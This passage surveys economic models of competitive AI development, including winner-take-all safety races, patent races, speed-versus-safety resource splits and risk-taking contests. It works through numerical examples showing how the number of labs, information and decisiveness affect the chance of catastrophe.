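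Unequal enmity also matters under public information, where the leader's caution depends on its rivals' enmity, not its own. Suppose the nearest rival is 0.2 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.4. The leader can then choose a safety level as high as 0.5 without being overtaken. If a third team joins 0.3 behind the leader with an enmity of 1, the leader has to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, even though the new team is in last place and never wins.

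Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a proposal in which firms pledge in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose firms with enmity of 1, which consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, pledge half the prize to causes they consider 40% as bad. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625. For two firms with public information and μ = 1, that lowers the risk from 67% to 49%. Firms have the most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, but they must trust the winner to pay.

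### Less decisive races

In the 2013 model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a two-team version, in which the teams are states competing for a dangerous military technology. If the scores are X₁ and X₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−m(X₁ − X₂)])

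where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 73% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the original winner-take-all contest.

When states know nothing about capabilities, or know only their own, a more decisive race is always at least as dangerous as a less decisive one. With public information, the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in an extremely indecisive one. In each case, this is because cutting corners isn't worth the danger if it hardly improves the chance of winning.

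Decisiveness (m) also determines whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that. States that know they are nearly level cut corners drastically if any small lead wins, but they quickly become careful once luck plays a larger part. A state that doesn't know where it stands adjusts more slowly, because it can't rule out being behind.

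At these particular values, the 2013 formulas put the risk in a perfectly decisive race at 49.5% with either kind of information. The example is therefore better evidence that openness helps in uncertain races than that it does harm in decisive ones. The harm is clearer at higher values of μ. For two teams with μ of at least 1 + e, the 2013 formulas make public information the more dangerous when

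μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e)

(The published article prints a cube in place of the first square.)

Luck also changes what a larger field does. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the race for two states, but the same kind of contest is easy to extend to n equally capable teams. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm(n − 1)/n². Balancing the gain against the cost as before gives

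s = n/[em(n − 1)], or 1 if that is smaller

With e = 1 and m = 4, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams, 69% for five and 75% for a hundred. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, but most of the increase comes from the first few extra teams, and the risk levels off instead of approaching 100%. In a large field, each team has less to fear from its own carelessness because it seldom wins, but it also gains less from cutting corners because it has so many others to beat.

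Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the danger, for instance through its own tests. A state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. With no information, e = 1, μ = 1 and a perfectly decisive race, each of two states chooses a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's precautions count. If both states' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. The original model therefore understates the danger when losers can cause accidents, because it leaves out those accidents and overstates how careful everybody would be.

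Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their information results with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They interpret this as a state racing because it wrongly thought it was weak. As an example of public information between close rivals, they cite the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, after which the United States sped up its own satellite project and launched four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but they show states hurrying or building more, not necessarily taking fewer precautions. They were also chosen as illustrations, so they can't test the theory.

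### Other assumptions

The model assumes that safety only slows a team down. If full safety slowed a team half as much, the score would be c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With no information, e = 1 and μ = 1, that change would lower the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two. If safety work made a team faster, every team would choose complete safety. In newer models, several of which Gan reviews, firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

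Teams also choose their level of safety once, without seeing what others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this rules out monitoring and coordination over time. In their own model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, there is a point beyond which neither continues. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

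Knowing a rival's actions can thus make a long race safer, while knowing its capability can make a one-shot race more dangerous. But better monitoring does not guarantee restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose their speed at every moment, racing and pausing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a state that is behind will wait until it catches up to use a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

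Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they make its practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. The effect of information has turned out to depend heavily on the details of the model. The finding that extra teams do harm has held up better, but the amount of harm varies a great deal.

### Paying to enter

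The number of teams is fixed in all these versions of the race, and taking part costs nothing, so no team has a reason to stay out. In an all-pay contest, by contrast, every participant pays for its effort and only the winner gets the prize. Naudé and Dimitri published such a model in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes it as a bidding contest that does not deal with safety.

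Suppose a team spends x on research and all teams together spend T. The team wins a prize worth 1 with probability ax/(b + T), where a is the best chance its technology could give it and b reflects the difficulty of the research. Each unit of research costs the team q. Its expected profit is then x[a/(b + T) − q], which is positive only while total spending is below

T = a/q − b

In the basic version, each team maximizes its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to make a loss. The team with the highest limit keeps spending until total spending reaches that limit. Every other team would then lose money by taking part, so only the most competitive team races, or several if they are exactly tied.

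For example, suppose two teams have a = 0.8 and b = 1, and research costs one team 0.08 per unit and the other 10% more. Their limits are 9 and about 8.1, so the lower-cost team spends 9 and the other never enters. If the lower-cost team cared about profit instead, it would spend only about 2.2 when alone, which leaves room for the other to enter. A second prize also leads teams to spend more, because finishing second is then worth something.

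Frontier AI does not match the basic version of the contest, since at least three companies are competing closely. But the contest shows that the number of competitors depends on costs and goals. A policy that makes entry more expensive could reduce that number without anyone having to decide who may take part.

A contest for entry could also change which kind of competitor remains. If the 10% cost difference in the example came from safety work, the careful team would stay out. The contest can therefore select for carelessness even when the race that follows does not, as in the 2013 model.

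## Speed against safety when a catastrophe would hit everyone

In the 2013 model, a team can go faster only by giving up safety. Companies can also go faster by spending more. Economists studied how rivals affect that spending in patent races long before anyone added a catastrophe to the models.

### Patent races without danger

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled n identical firms that each pay for research once, at the start. A firm that pays x makes the discovery at a random date, at an average rate of h(x) per year, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm pays less when it has more rivals, because its payment is less likely to earn anything. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because the expected wait is 1/(n·h(x)) and adding firms raises n by a larger proportion than it lowers h(x).

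*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes Loury's model so that firms pay a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until one of them wins. With this change, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result.

The results differ because of what a firm gives up by winning. In Lee and Wilde's race, a firm that hasn't won yet can still expect some profit from continuing, and winning ends the race, so the gain from winning is the prize minus that expected profit. Extra rivals shrink the expected profit, which makes winning now worth more, so the firm spends faster. In Loury's race, the firm spends the money at the start, so extra rivals only reduce its chance of getting it back.

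For example, suppose the prize is worth 1, nobody discounts the future, Lee and Wilde's fixed sum is zero, and a firm's yearly discovery rate is the square root of its spending.

| Firms | Paid at the start: spending per firm | Paid at the start: expected wait | Paid as they go: yearly spending per firm | Paid as they go: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.41 years | 0.11 | 1.50 years |
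| 5 | 0.080 | 0.71 years | 0.20 | 0.45 years |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.47 years | 0.22 | 0.21 years |

Even the firms that pay as they go each spend less over the whole race when there are more of them (0.17 with two firms and 0.05 with ten), because the race ends sooner. Frontier AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for data centres mostly early on and for salaries and electricity as they go. So we can't tell from these models whether an extra rival makes each AI company work harder, but in all of them the first success comes sooner.

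Even without a catastrophe, research can move faster than is best for society. Loury showed that firms spend more than is good for society, since each ignores how much it reduces its rivals' chances, and that too many firms may enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition can push innovation past the best level for society, and that research may be too fast yet involve too little risk-taking. By risk-taking they mean backing uncertain projects, not endangering people, so their result doesn't contradict the worry about careless AI developers.

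All this assumes that the winner can keep others out. Gilbert (2006) surveys the theory and evidence in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when rivals can make the same invention and use it too. In the second case, each extra rival reduces the market share an inventor can expect. If AI companies can soon match one another's models, having more competitors may give each company less reason to hurry than it would have in a patent race.

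### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which winning could cause a disaster. Firms compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster if it succeeds.

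They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. They also find a critical number of firms above which a firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain.

A simpler model of the race, with equations and numbers chosen for illustration, reproduces these results. Each of n firms has resources R and spends a share z of them on speed. A firm reaches AGI at a rate of zR per year, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is also z. A safe success gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every firm −1.

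Winning is then worth (1 − z) − z, or 1 − 2z, on average. Let U be the discounted value to a firm of being in the race, including the chance that a rival causes a disaster. If the firm moves a little more of its resources into speed, its expected gains per year change in proportion to 1 − 4z (the derivative of z(1 − 2z)). But the race also tends to end sooner, which costs the firm U in the same proportion. It therefore chooses z so that

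1 − 4z = U

If U, the value of being in the race, is zero, the firm accepts a 25% chance of disaster (z). It is more careful than that when U is positive and less careful when U is negative. In this example, U is zero with three firms, because each firm's one-third share of a 75% chance of success offsets the 25% chance of disaster. Three is therefore the number of firms above which U turns negative.

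The table gives the chance that the winning system is disastrous, where r is the yearly discount rate.

| Firms | Each has resources r | Each has resources 10r | All share a pool of 20r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | 30% |

In the last column, total speed is about 30% higher with five firms than with two, although the five have no more resources in total. With five firms, each would prefer that there were no race, because AGI's arrival leaves it 0.13 worse off on average. But each still tries to win, because a winner can expect to gain 0.44, while a firm that loses to a rival can expect to lose 0.28.

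### When more resources make firms safer

The two middle columns show a less obvious result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

Richer firms finish sooner, so they discount the outcome less and U moves further from zero. With two firms, U is positive and grows with the firms' resources. Each firm then has more to lose by ending the race with a rushed win, so it puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With five firms, U is negative. When all five are richer, the likely loss comes sooner, and only winning offers any compensation, so each firm puts a larger share into speed. Limiting every firm's chips would therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race but could increase it in a race between two.

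The sign can also depend on the technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the amount of computing spent on it, raised to the power β. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the amount spent on safety, raised to the power α, but shrink with performance raised to the power θ, because a more powerful system is harder to make safe.

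If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and get 16% worse when θ is 1.5. In Jensen and colleagues' calculations for two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Whether cheaper chips are dangerous therefore depends on both the number of companies and how quickly safety gets harder as AI improves, which nobody has measured well.

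Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can reduce safety. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious developer often has this effect if that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival.

### Mergers, promises and a public laboratory

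Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. The stripped-down model of the race gives an idea of when each does.

A merger removes a competitor but keeps its resources in the race. If two firms with resources of 10r each merge, the chance of disaster falls from 21% to 12%. Closing one firm instead would leave the other with 10r and a 14% chance of disaster, so the merger is slightly safer as well as faster.

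A firm can also gain by committing to go slower. UChicago Harris reports that in the researchers' model, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. Suppose one of the two firms commits to cutting its share for speed from 21.4% to 18%. The other then cuts its own to 20.4%, and the winner's risk falls from 21.4% to 19.3%. The first firm is better off (its U rises from 0.146 to 0.152), though its rival gains more. But if the first firm cuts its share to 10%, its U falls to 0.124. A self-interested firm would therefore make only a modest promise, and that promise has to be credible because the firm would gain by quietly breaking it.

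The case for a public laboratory is that it could win safely and might also lead private firms to take less risk. Suppose it has the same resources as each firm but spends only 10% of them on speed. When it joins two private firms, the winner's risk falls from 21.4% to 20.3%, entirely because the laboratory sometimes wins. The private firms respond to the extra competitor by taking slightly more risk, 22.6% instead of 21.4%. When it joins five, they take very slightly less risk, and the winner's risk falls from 28.2% to 27.0%. In this example, the laboratory helps mainly through selection, and it makes its rivals more cautious only if they already expect the race to leave them worse off.

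### When the most reckless player sets the pace

One of the three researchers had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful.

In Polborn's model, N players each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. A looser version is stronger in the contest that follows, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest version anybody chooses. If no catastrophe happens, a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to a power m, which measures how decisive the contest is. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and player i values winning at πᵢ.

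All players end up equally lax, even if they value winning differently. Anyone stricter than the most lax player could relax to that level and improve its chances of winning without adding danger. The player who values winning most, the most reckless in Polborn's terms, has the strongest reason to relax further, so that player alone determines which shared levels can last.

Polborn illustrates these values with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that, which amounts to valuing a win at zero. He later settled on accepting a risk of up to about three in a million.

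Now let all players value winning at a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost them, and let the danger rise in a straight line as restrictions loosen. The chance of catastrophe in the most careful equilibrium is then:

| Players | m = 3 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

(Polborn's own formula gives lower figures for ten players, 2.6% and 21%. It rules out only slight changes by one player, and with ten players somebody could gain by loosening a lot. The table uses the full equilibrium condition, which Polborn also states.)

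A single developer would take no risk in this model. Adding a first rival leads developers to take risks, and each further rival reduces that risk slightly. When all N developers are evenly matched, loosening precautions by 1% raises a developer's chance of winning by about m(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which falls as more rivals join. The extra danger harms the developer nearly as much as before, because a catastrophe kills it regardless of how many others die too.

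Armstrong and colleagues reached a different result because in their model a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, and any one team seldom wins when many compete. In Polborn's model every player releases something, so a player's carelessness can be fatal even if that player would have lost the race. If AI companies all deploy powerful systems at about the same time, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth.

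But adding players lowers the risk only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the players already there. If two players value winning at 0.1 and a third joins who values it at 0.5, the risk at m = 3 rises from 6.7% to 22%. The newcomer wins only a third of the time, like the others, but its attitude determines how cautious everyone is. Larger fields are more likely to include such a player. The model also always has a second equilibrium in which every player drops all restrictions, because no player can make the world safer by being strict alone.

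The danger of a catastrophe restrains Polborn's players because relaxing safety increases that danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race without this restraint, in which each player decides when to deploy and the same catastrophe term appears in everyone's payoff. The term cancels when a player compares deploying now with waiting, so even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't delay anyone. This holds only if a player's own timing hardly changes the danger. If deploying early adds risk that waiting would avoid, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

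### The price of a month's delay

Gan quantifies that extra risk with a model of the takeoff period, from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Delay helps because safety research continues and makes each later stage less dangerous, but it also adds months of exposure at each stage.

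Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab would lower the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazards over the period. There are N labs and each accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone lowers the total by only V/N. The delay costs that lab something in two ways:

- Its rewards come a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of the prize falls, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N.

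Here κ is the sensitivity of the contest to timing. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The symbol π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize and B is what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

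The delay would be justified under a rule that binds all labs equally whenever V ≥ r, because the whole hazard is counted and no lab's odds change. The difference consists of (N − 1)r, from the harm to others that each lab leaves out of its calculation, and κ(N − 1)π, from the contest.

With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Discounting then adds 0.25% to the hurdle, the uncounted harm adds 0.5%, and the contest adds 7.5%. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times what a common rule requires. Each further month of delay is worth less as labs slow down, so a lab with a high hurdle stops slowing down sooner.

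Leaving out the harm to others also multiplies the pull of the contest by N, so the share of the risk that the contest explains depends on which of the two Gan removes first. With both forces, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. It would be 12% without the contest, 33% if labs still competed but each counted all the harm from its own research, and 6% with neither force. The contest explains 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% if Gan removes it first, 39% if Gan removes it second, and 65% on average.

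### From two labs to four

The chance of a catastrophe rises steeply with the number of labs:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
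| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted κ to that pace, so the row for three labs is an input to the model. The model derives the other rows from that one and further assumptions, such as how quickly safety research produces results, so none of these percentages is a forecast.

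The common rule is also extreme. It almost stops capability research for years, and it maximises the labs' joint profit while giving no weight to customers or people outside the industry. A rule that could delay AI by no more than a year would do only slightly better than removing one of the three labs. Making the contest half as sensitive to timing would have a similar effect, reducing the risk with three labs to 49%.

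The result for four or five labs deserves the least weight. Safety gets a fixed 5% of their computing power, and they spend the other 95% on capability research, leaving nothing for customers. No real company could operate that way for 15 months. The labs' payoffs don't include income from customers, so the model doesn't penalize them for serving none.

If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%. The contest explains 44% of the gap on average, so uncounted harm becomes the larger part. Below about 12%, Gan can't make the model fit, because discounting and uncounted harm would be enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, below that threshold, though they didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

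### Does an extra lab add danger of its own?

In the table, industry hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's project becomes less dangerous when another lab joins. Gan assumes this to isolate the change in incentives, but a real project wouldn't become safer because a rival started one.

Gan therefore also fixes the hazard per lab at its level in the three-lab case. Each lab then counts the same part of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

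V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The contest part now rises and then falls, because π shrinks as more labs share the stakes. With Gan's values, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Labs would therefore race slightly less hard in a field of four or five than in a field of three. This resembles Polborn's result, and the reason is similar, since a lab's own contribution to the danger no longer shrinks as the field grows.

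Total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, because more projects are running. To offset the risk added by a fourth lab, all four would have to cut their projects' hazard by a quarter. In Gan's calibration, that means spending slightly less than 25% of computing power on capability research. At that level, a further month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by less than 0.07, but labs with a hurdle of 8.0% stop slowing down well before they reach it.

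So the effect of adding a competitor depends on whether it brings new resources. Splitting an existing company in two leaves total resources unchanged, as in the fixed pool of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and the danger comes from a shift towards speed. A newcomer that brings its own chips and researchers adds a new source of accidents.

### Publishing everything and slowing down alone

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also move the whole field forward, so its share of the benefit from speed would be as small as its share of the harm. Removing the contest alone would leave labs spending 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and full publication would lower that to 0.06%.

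Gan treats this as an ideal case. Delayed publication or unshared research would bring back part of the contest, and rivals abroad could use the findings too. The model also assumes a fixed number of labs. But published findings would make it easier for others to reach the frontier, and if each project carries its own risk, these newcomers could offset some of the benefit.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three labs drops to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

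When one lab holds back, its rivals may not slow down. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but they are also in closer contention, which makes extra speed more valuable. If the lab holds back only slightly, the greater potential loss outweighs the value of speed only when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is three times, exactly the value Gan assumes, so rivals don't respond to a small step by one lab. With a smaller prize they would speed up. The commitments that help in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues could therefore backfire in a race where losers still do well.

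Requiring more safety research has a similar weakness if labs can still choose their speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, three racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits.

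In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't make its restraint conditional on what the others do. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can set that condition, which makes it possible for them to pause without an outside rule.

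## Choosing risky methods when only first place pays

A competitor that can't outspend its rivals and won't skip safety work can still gamble on an untried method. The gamble widens the spread of possible results without raising the average, so the entrant may end up far ahead or with nothing. Skipping safety work, by contrast, raises an entrant's average speed and makes its system more dangerous. Some choices both skip safety work and widen the spread of results. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) gives working hastily instead of thoroughly as an example of a risky method.

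### Why a prize for first place rewards spread

March (1991) found that a wide spread of results helps an organisation more when it has more rivals. If all contestants can choose their own spread, they all have this reason to widen it. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets contestants choose any distribution of results that has a given average and never falls below zero.

In equilibrium, a contestant's chance of winning must rise in a straight line with its result. If the chance rose faster at some point, contestants could gain by swapping middling results for a mixture of higher and lower ones, and they would keep doing so until the advantage disappeared. Let n be the number of contestants, set the average result at 1, and let F(x) be the chance that a given rival scores below x. With a single prize, this gives

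F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x/n, for results between 0 and n

| Contestants | Highest possible result | Median result | Winner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 5.3 |

The contestants are equally able in every row. With ten of them, most results are close to zero and the winner's is usually spectacular.

Earlier models often allowed only symmetric gambles, where good and bad surprises are equally likely. In some of those models, contestants take as much risk as they can whenever fewer than half of them win a prize, so going from three contestants to ten for a single prize makes no difference. When contestants can choose lopsided gambles, each extra rival leads them to take more risk. Fang and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by having participants design their own gambles. Adding contestants without adding prizes made the gambles wider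 and more lopsided, as the theory predicts.

A failed gamble in research often hurts only the lab that took it. A training method that produces a weak model, for example, wastes that lab's computing time. If society will use only the best design, gambling is even useful, because wider variation in quality among designs raises the expected quality of the best one. But a method that produces a powerful model nobody knows how to test could harm everyone, even if the lab runs all its usual tests. Gambling can also affect safety indirectly, by changing which lab wins.

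### When an extra contestant makes an able winner less likely

Hvide and Kristiansen studied this indirect effect in a model with able and less able contestants. Each contestant knows its own type but not its rivals', and chooses between a safe and a risky method. There are four possible results, from worst to best:

1. a failed gamble by anybody
2. the safe result of a less able contestant
3. the safe result of an able contestant
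4. a successful gamble by anybody

The best result wins, and a lottery settles ties. Suppose half of all potential contestants are able. A gamble succeeds 25% of the time for an able contestant and 20% for a less able one.

With two contestants, a less able one that plays safe wins only if its rival is also less able and it wins the lottery. That gives it a 25% chance of winning, compared with 20% if it gambles, so it plays safe. An able contestant also plays safe, since that gives it a 75% chance. An able contestant therefore wins whenever at least one is present, which happens 75% of the time.

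With a third contestant, the winner would be able 87.5% of the time if everyone still played safe, because three contestants are more likely than two to include an able one. But a less able contestant that plays safe could now win only if both rivals were also less able and it won a three-way lottery. Its chance would fall to about 8%, compared with 20% if it gambled, so it gambles. Able contestants still do better by playing safe.

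An able contestant then wins if no gamble succeeds and at least one able contestant is present. Each contestant has a 10% chance of being a less able one whose gamble succeeds, and a 40% chance of being a less able one whose gamble fails. The probability that an able contestant wins is therefore

0.9³ − 0.4³ = 0.665

This is lower than the 75% for two contestants. (The 2000 version of the paper prints 48.5% because of an arithmetical slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

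| Contestants | At least one is able | An able one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 58% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 56% |

With six contestants, able ones start to gamble too. In an infinitely large field, everybody gambles, and the winner is one of the many whose gamble succeeded. Able contestants make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.20), or 5/9, of that group. The winner is therefore much more likely to be able in a contest of two than in an infinitely large one, where the chance is barely better than if the winner were picked at random.

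Raising the quality of contestants can have the same effect as adding more of them. In this example with two contestants, raising the chance that each is able from 59% to 61% is enough to make the less able gamble. The chance that an able contestant wins then falls from 83% to 75%.

The effect on safety depends on whether the more able contestants are also the more cautious. If the able contestants have a caution of 0.9 and the others 0.7, adding the third contestant lowers the winner's expected safety from 0.85 to 0.833. If those caution levels are swapped, expected safety rises from 0.75 to 0.767. Both changes are small. They result from a change in the contestants' behaviour, but they count as selection effects because each contestant's caution stays the same.

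The example shows that an extra contestant can do harm, but not how often. Hvide and Kristiansen found similar cases in simulations with bell-shaped results and three levels of ability. When they let contestants widen a bell curve without limit, the less able chose so much spread that the contest became pure luck. Spadoni and Potters have studied in the laboratory whether real people gamble in this way.

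### Why limiting the field can help

The result above depends on contestants having just two methods to choose from. In *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2022) let contestants choose any gamble with a given average, as in the model of Fang and colleagues. A fraction θ of contestants are strong, and a strong contestant's average result is r times a weak one's.

A weak contestant can concede to strong rivals and try only to beat other weak ones. Or it can challenge the strong, accepting many results near zero in exchange for an occasional very high one. When there is one prize, weak contestants concede as long as

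(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1/(θr + 1 − θ)

The left side is the chance that all of a contestant's rivals are weak. It shrinks as the field grows, while the right side stays the same, so the weak eventually start to challenge. From then on, everyone's chance of winning is proportional to their average result, and the probability that the winner is strong is

θr/(θr + 1 − θ)

This formula does not include the number of contestants. Suppose half of all contestants are strong and the strong average four times as much as the weak. A strong contestant then wins 75% of the time with two contestants and 80% of the time with three or more. If the ablest contestant always won, a strong one would win 87.5% of the time with three contestants and 99.9% with ten.

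In this model, adding contestants who are as likely to be strong as the existing ones never lowers the winner's expected ability, but beyond some point it only increases the gambling. If weak contestants already challenge strong ones, adding newcomers who are less likely to be strong lowers the winner's expected ability. Fang and Noe contrast this with contests in which luck is outside the contestants' control, where a larger field always raises the winner's expected ability.

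Besides limiting the field, an organiser can reduce gambling by treating all results above some level as equal, which removes the reward for spectacular ones. As long as that level is no lower than a strong contestant's average, the winner is just as likely to be strong as before. Offering more prizes also helps, but the organiser may need many. In one of Fang and Noe's examples, there are eight contestants, and the strong ones average twice as much as the weak ones. The weak concede only if there are at least six prizes. With a single prize, the winner is strong 67% of the time.

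These models describe an organiser who wants to find the best contestant. The AI race has no such organiser, though governments can influence entry and buyers can spread their contracts among several companies. Restricting entry by ability also does nothing for safety unless more able competitors tend to be more cautious.

### A bolder contestant against an abler one

Boldness can also help contestants win by making them willing to spend more. March and Sahm (2018), in *Contests as selection mechanisms*, study a contest between two people who buy chances of winning, like lottery tickets. (This is Christoph March, not the author of the 1991 paper.) The abler contestant gets more tickets for the same money. Neither gets money back, so a contestant who dislikes risk usually spends less.

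The less able contestant can become the favourite if the ratio between the contestants' levels of risk aversion is larger than the ratio between their abilities, and the prize is big enough for risk to matter a lot to them.

For example, suppose one contestant is twice as able as the other but four times as averse to risk. In March and Sahm's equations, the two win equally often at a certain prize size, and the less able one wins more often if the prize is larger. At that size, the abler contestant would accept a sure payment of as little as 16% of the prize in place of a 50% chance of winning it, while the less able one would want at least 37%. Both are quite averse to risk, especially the abler one.

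March and Sahm then ran the contest with 192 participants in a Munich laboratory. When the bolder contestant had half the rival's ability and the prize was small, their chance of winning was about 21 percentage points lower than in an equal contest. Making the prize five times as large raised that chance by at most about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Greater boldness made up for some of the gap in ability, but the less able contestant was never more likely to win than the rival.

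Boldness in this contest means being willing to lose one's own money. A founder who would risk bankruptcy may still be careful about other people's safety. So even if large prizes favour bold companies, those companies need not be the least cautious in the sense of s.

### Riskier and more similar research

Dasgupta and Stiglitz found in 1980 that rival firms may take less risk in their research than is best for society. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (1986), de Meza and Klette contradict this for a winner-take-all patent race. They show that if invention times are distributed symmetrically, firms never choose safer research than is best for society and may choose riskier research.

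Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) found in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* that the answer depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how much firms dislike risk. They also found that neither firms nor society prefers similar projects as such.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing firms. In the model, society benefits only from the better result, and the winner receives its full value. The firms choose projects that are too risky and too similar.

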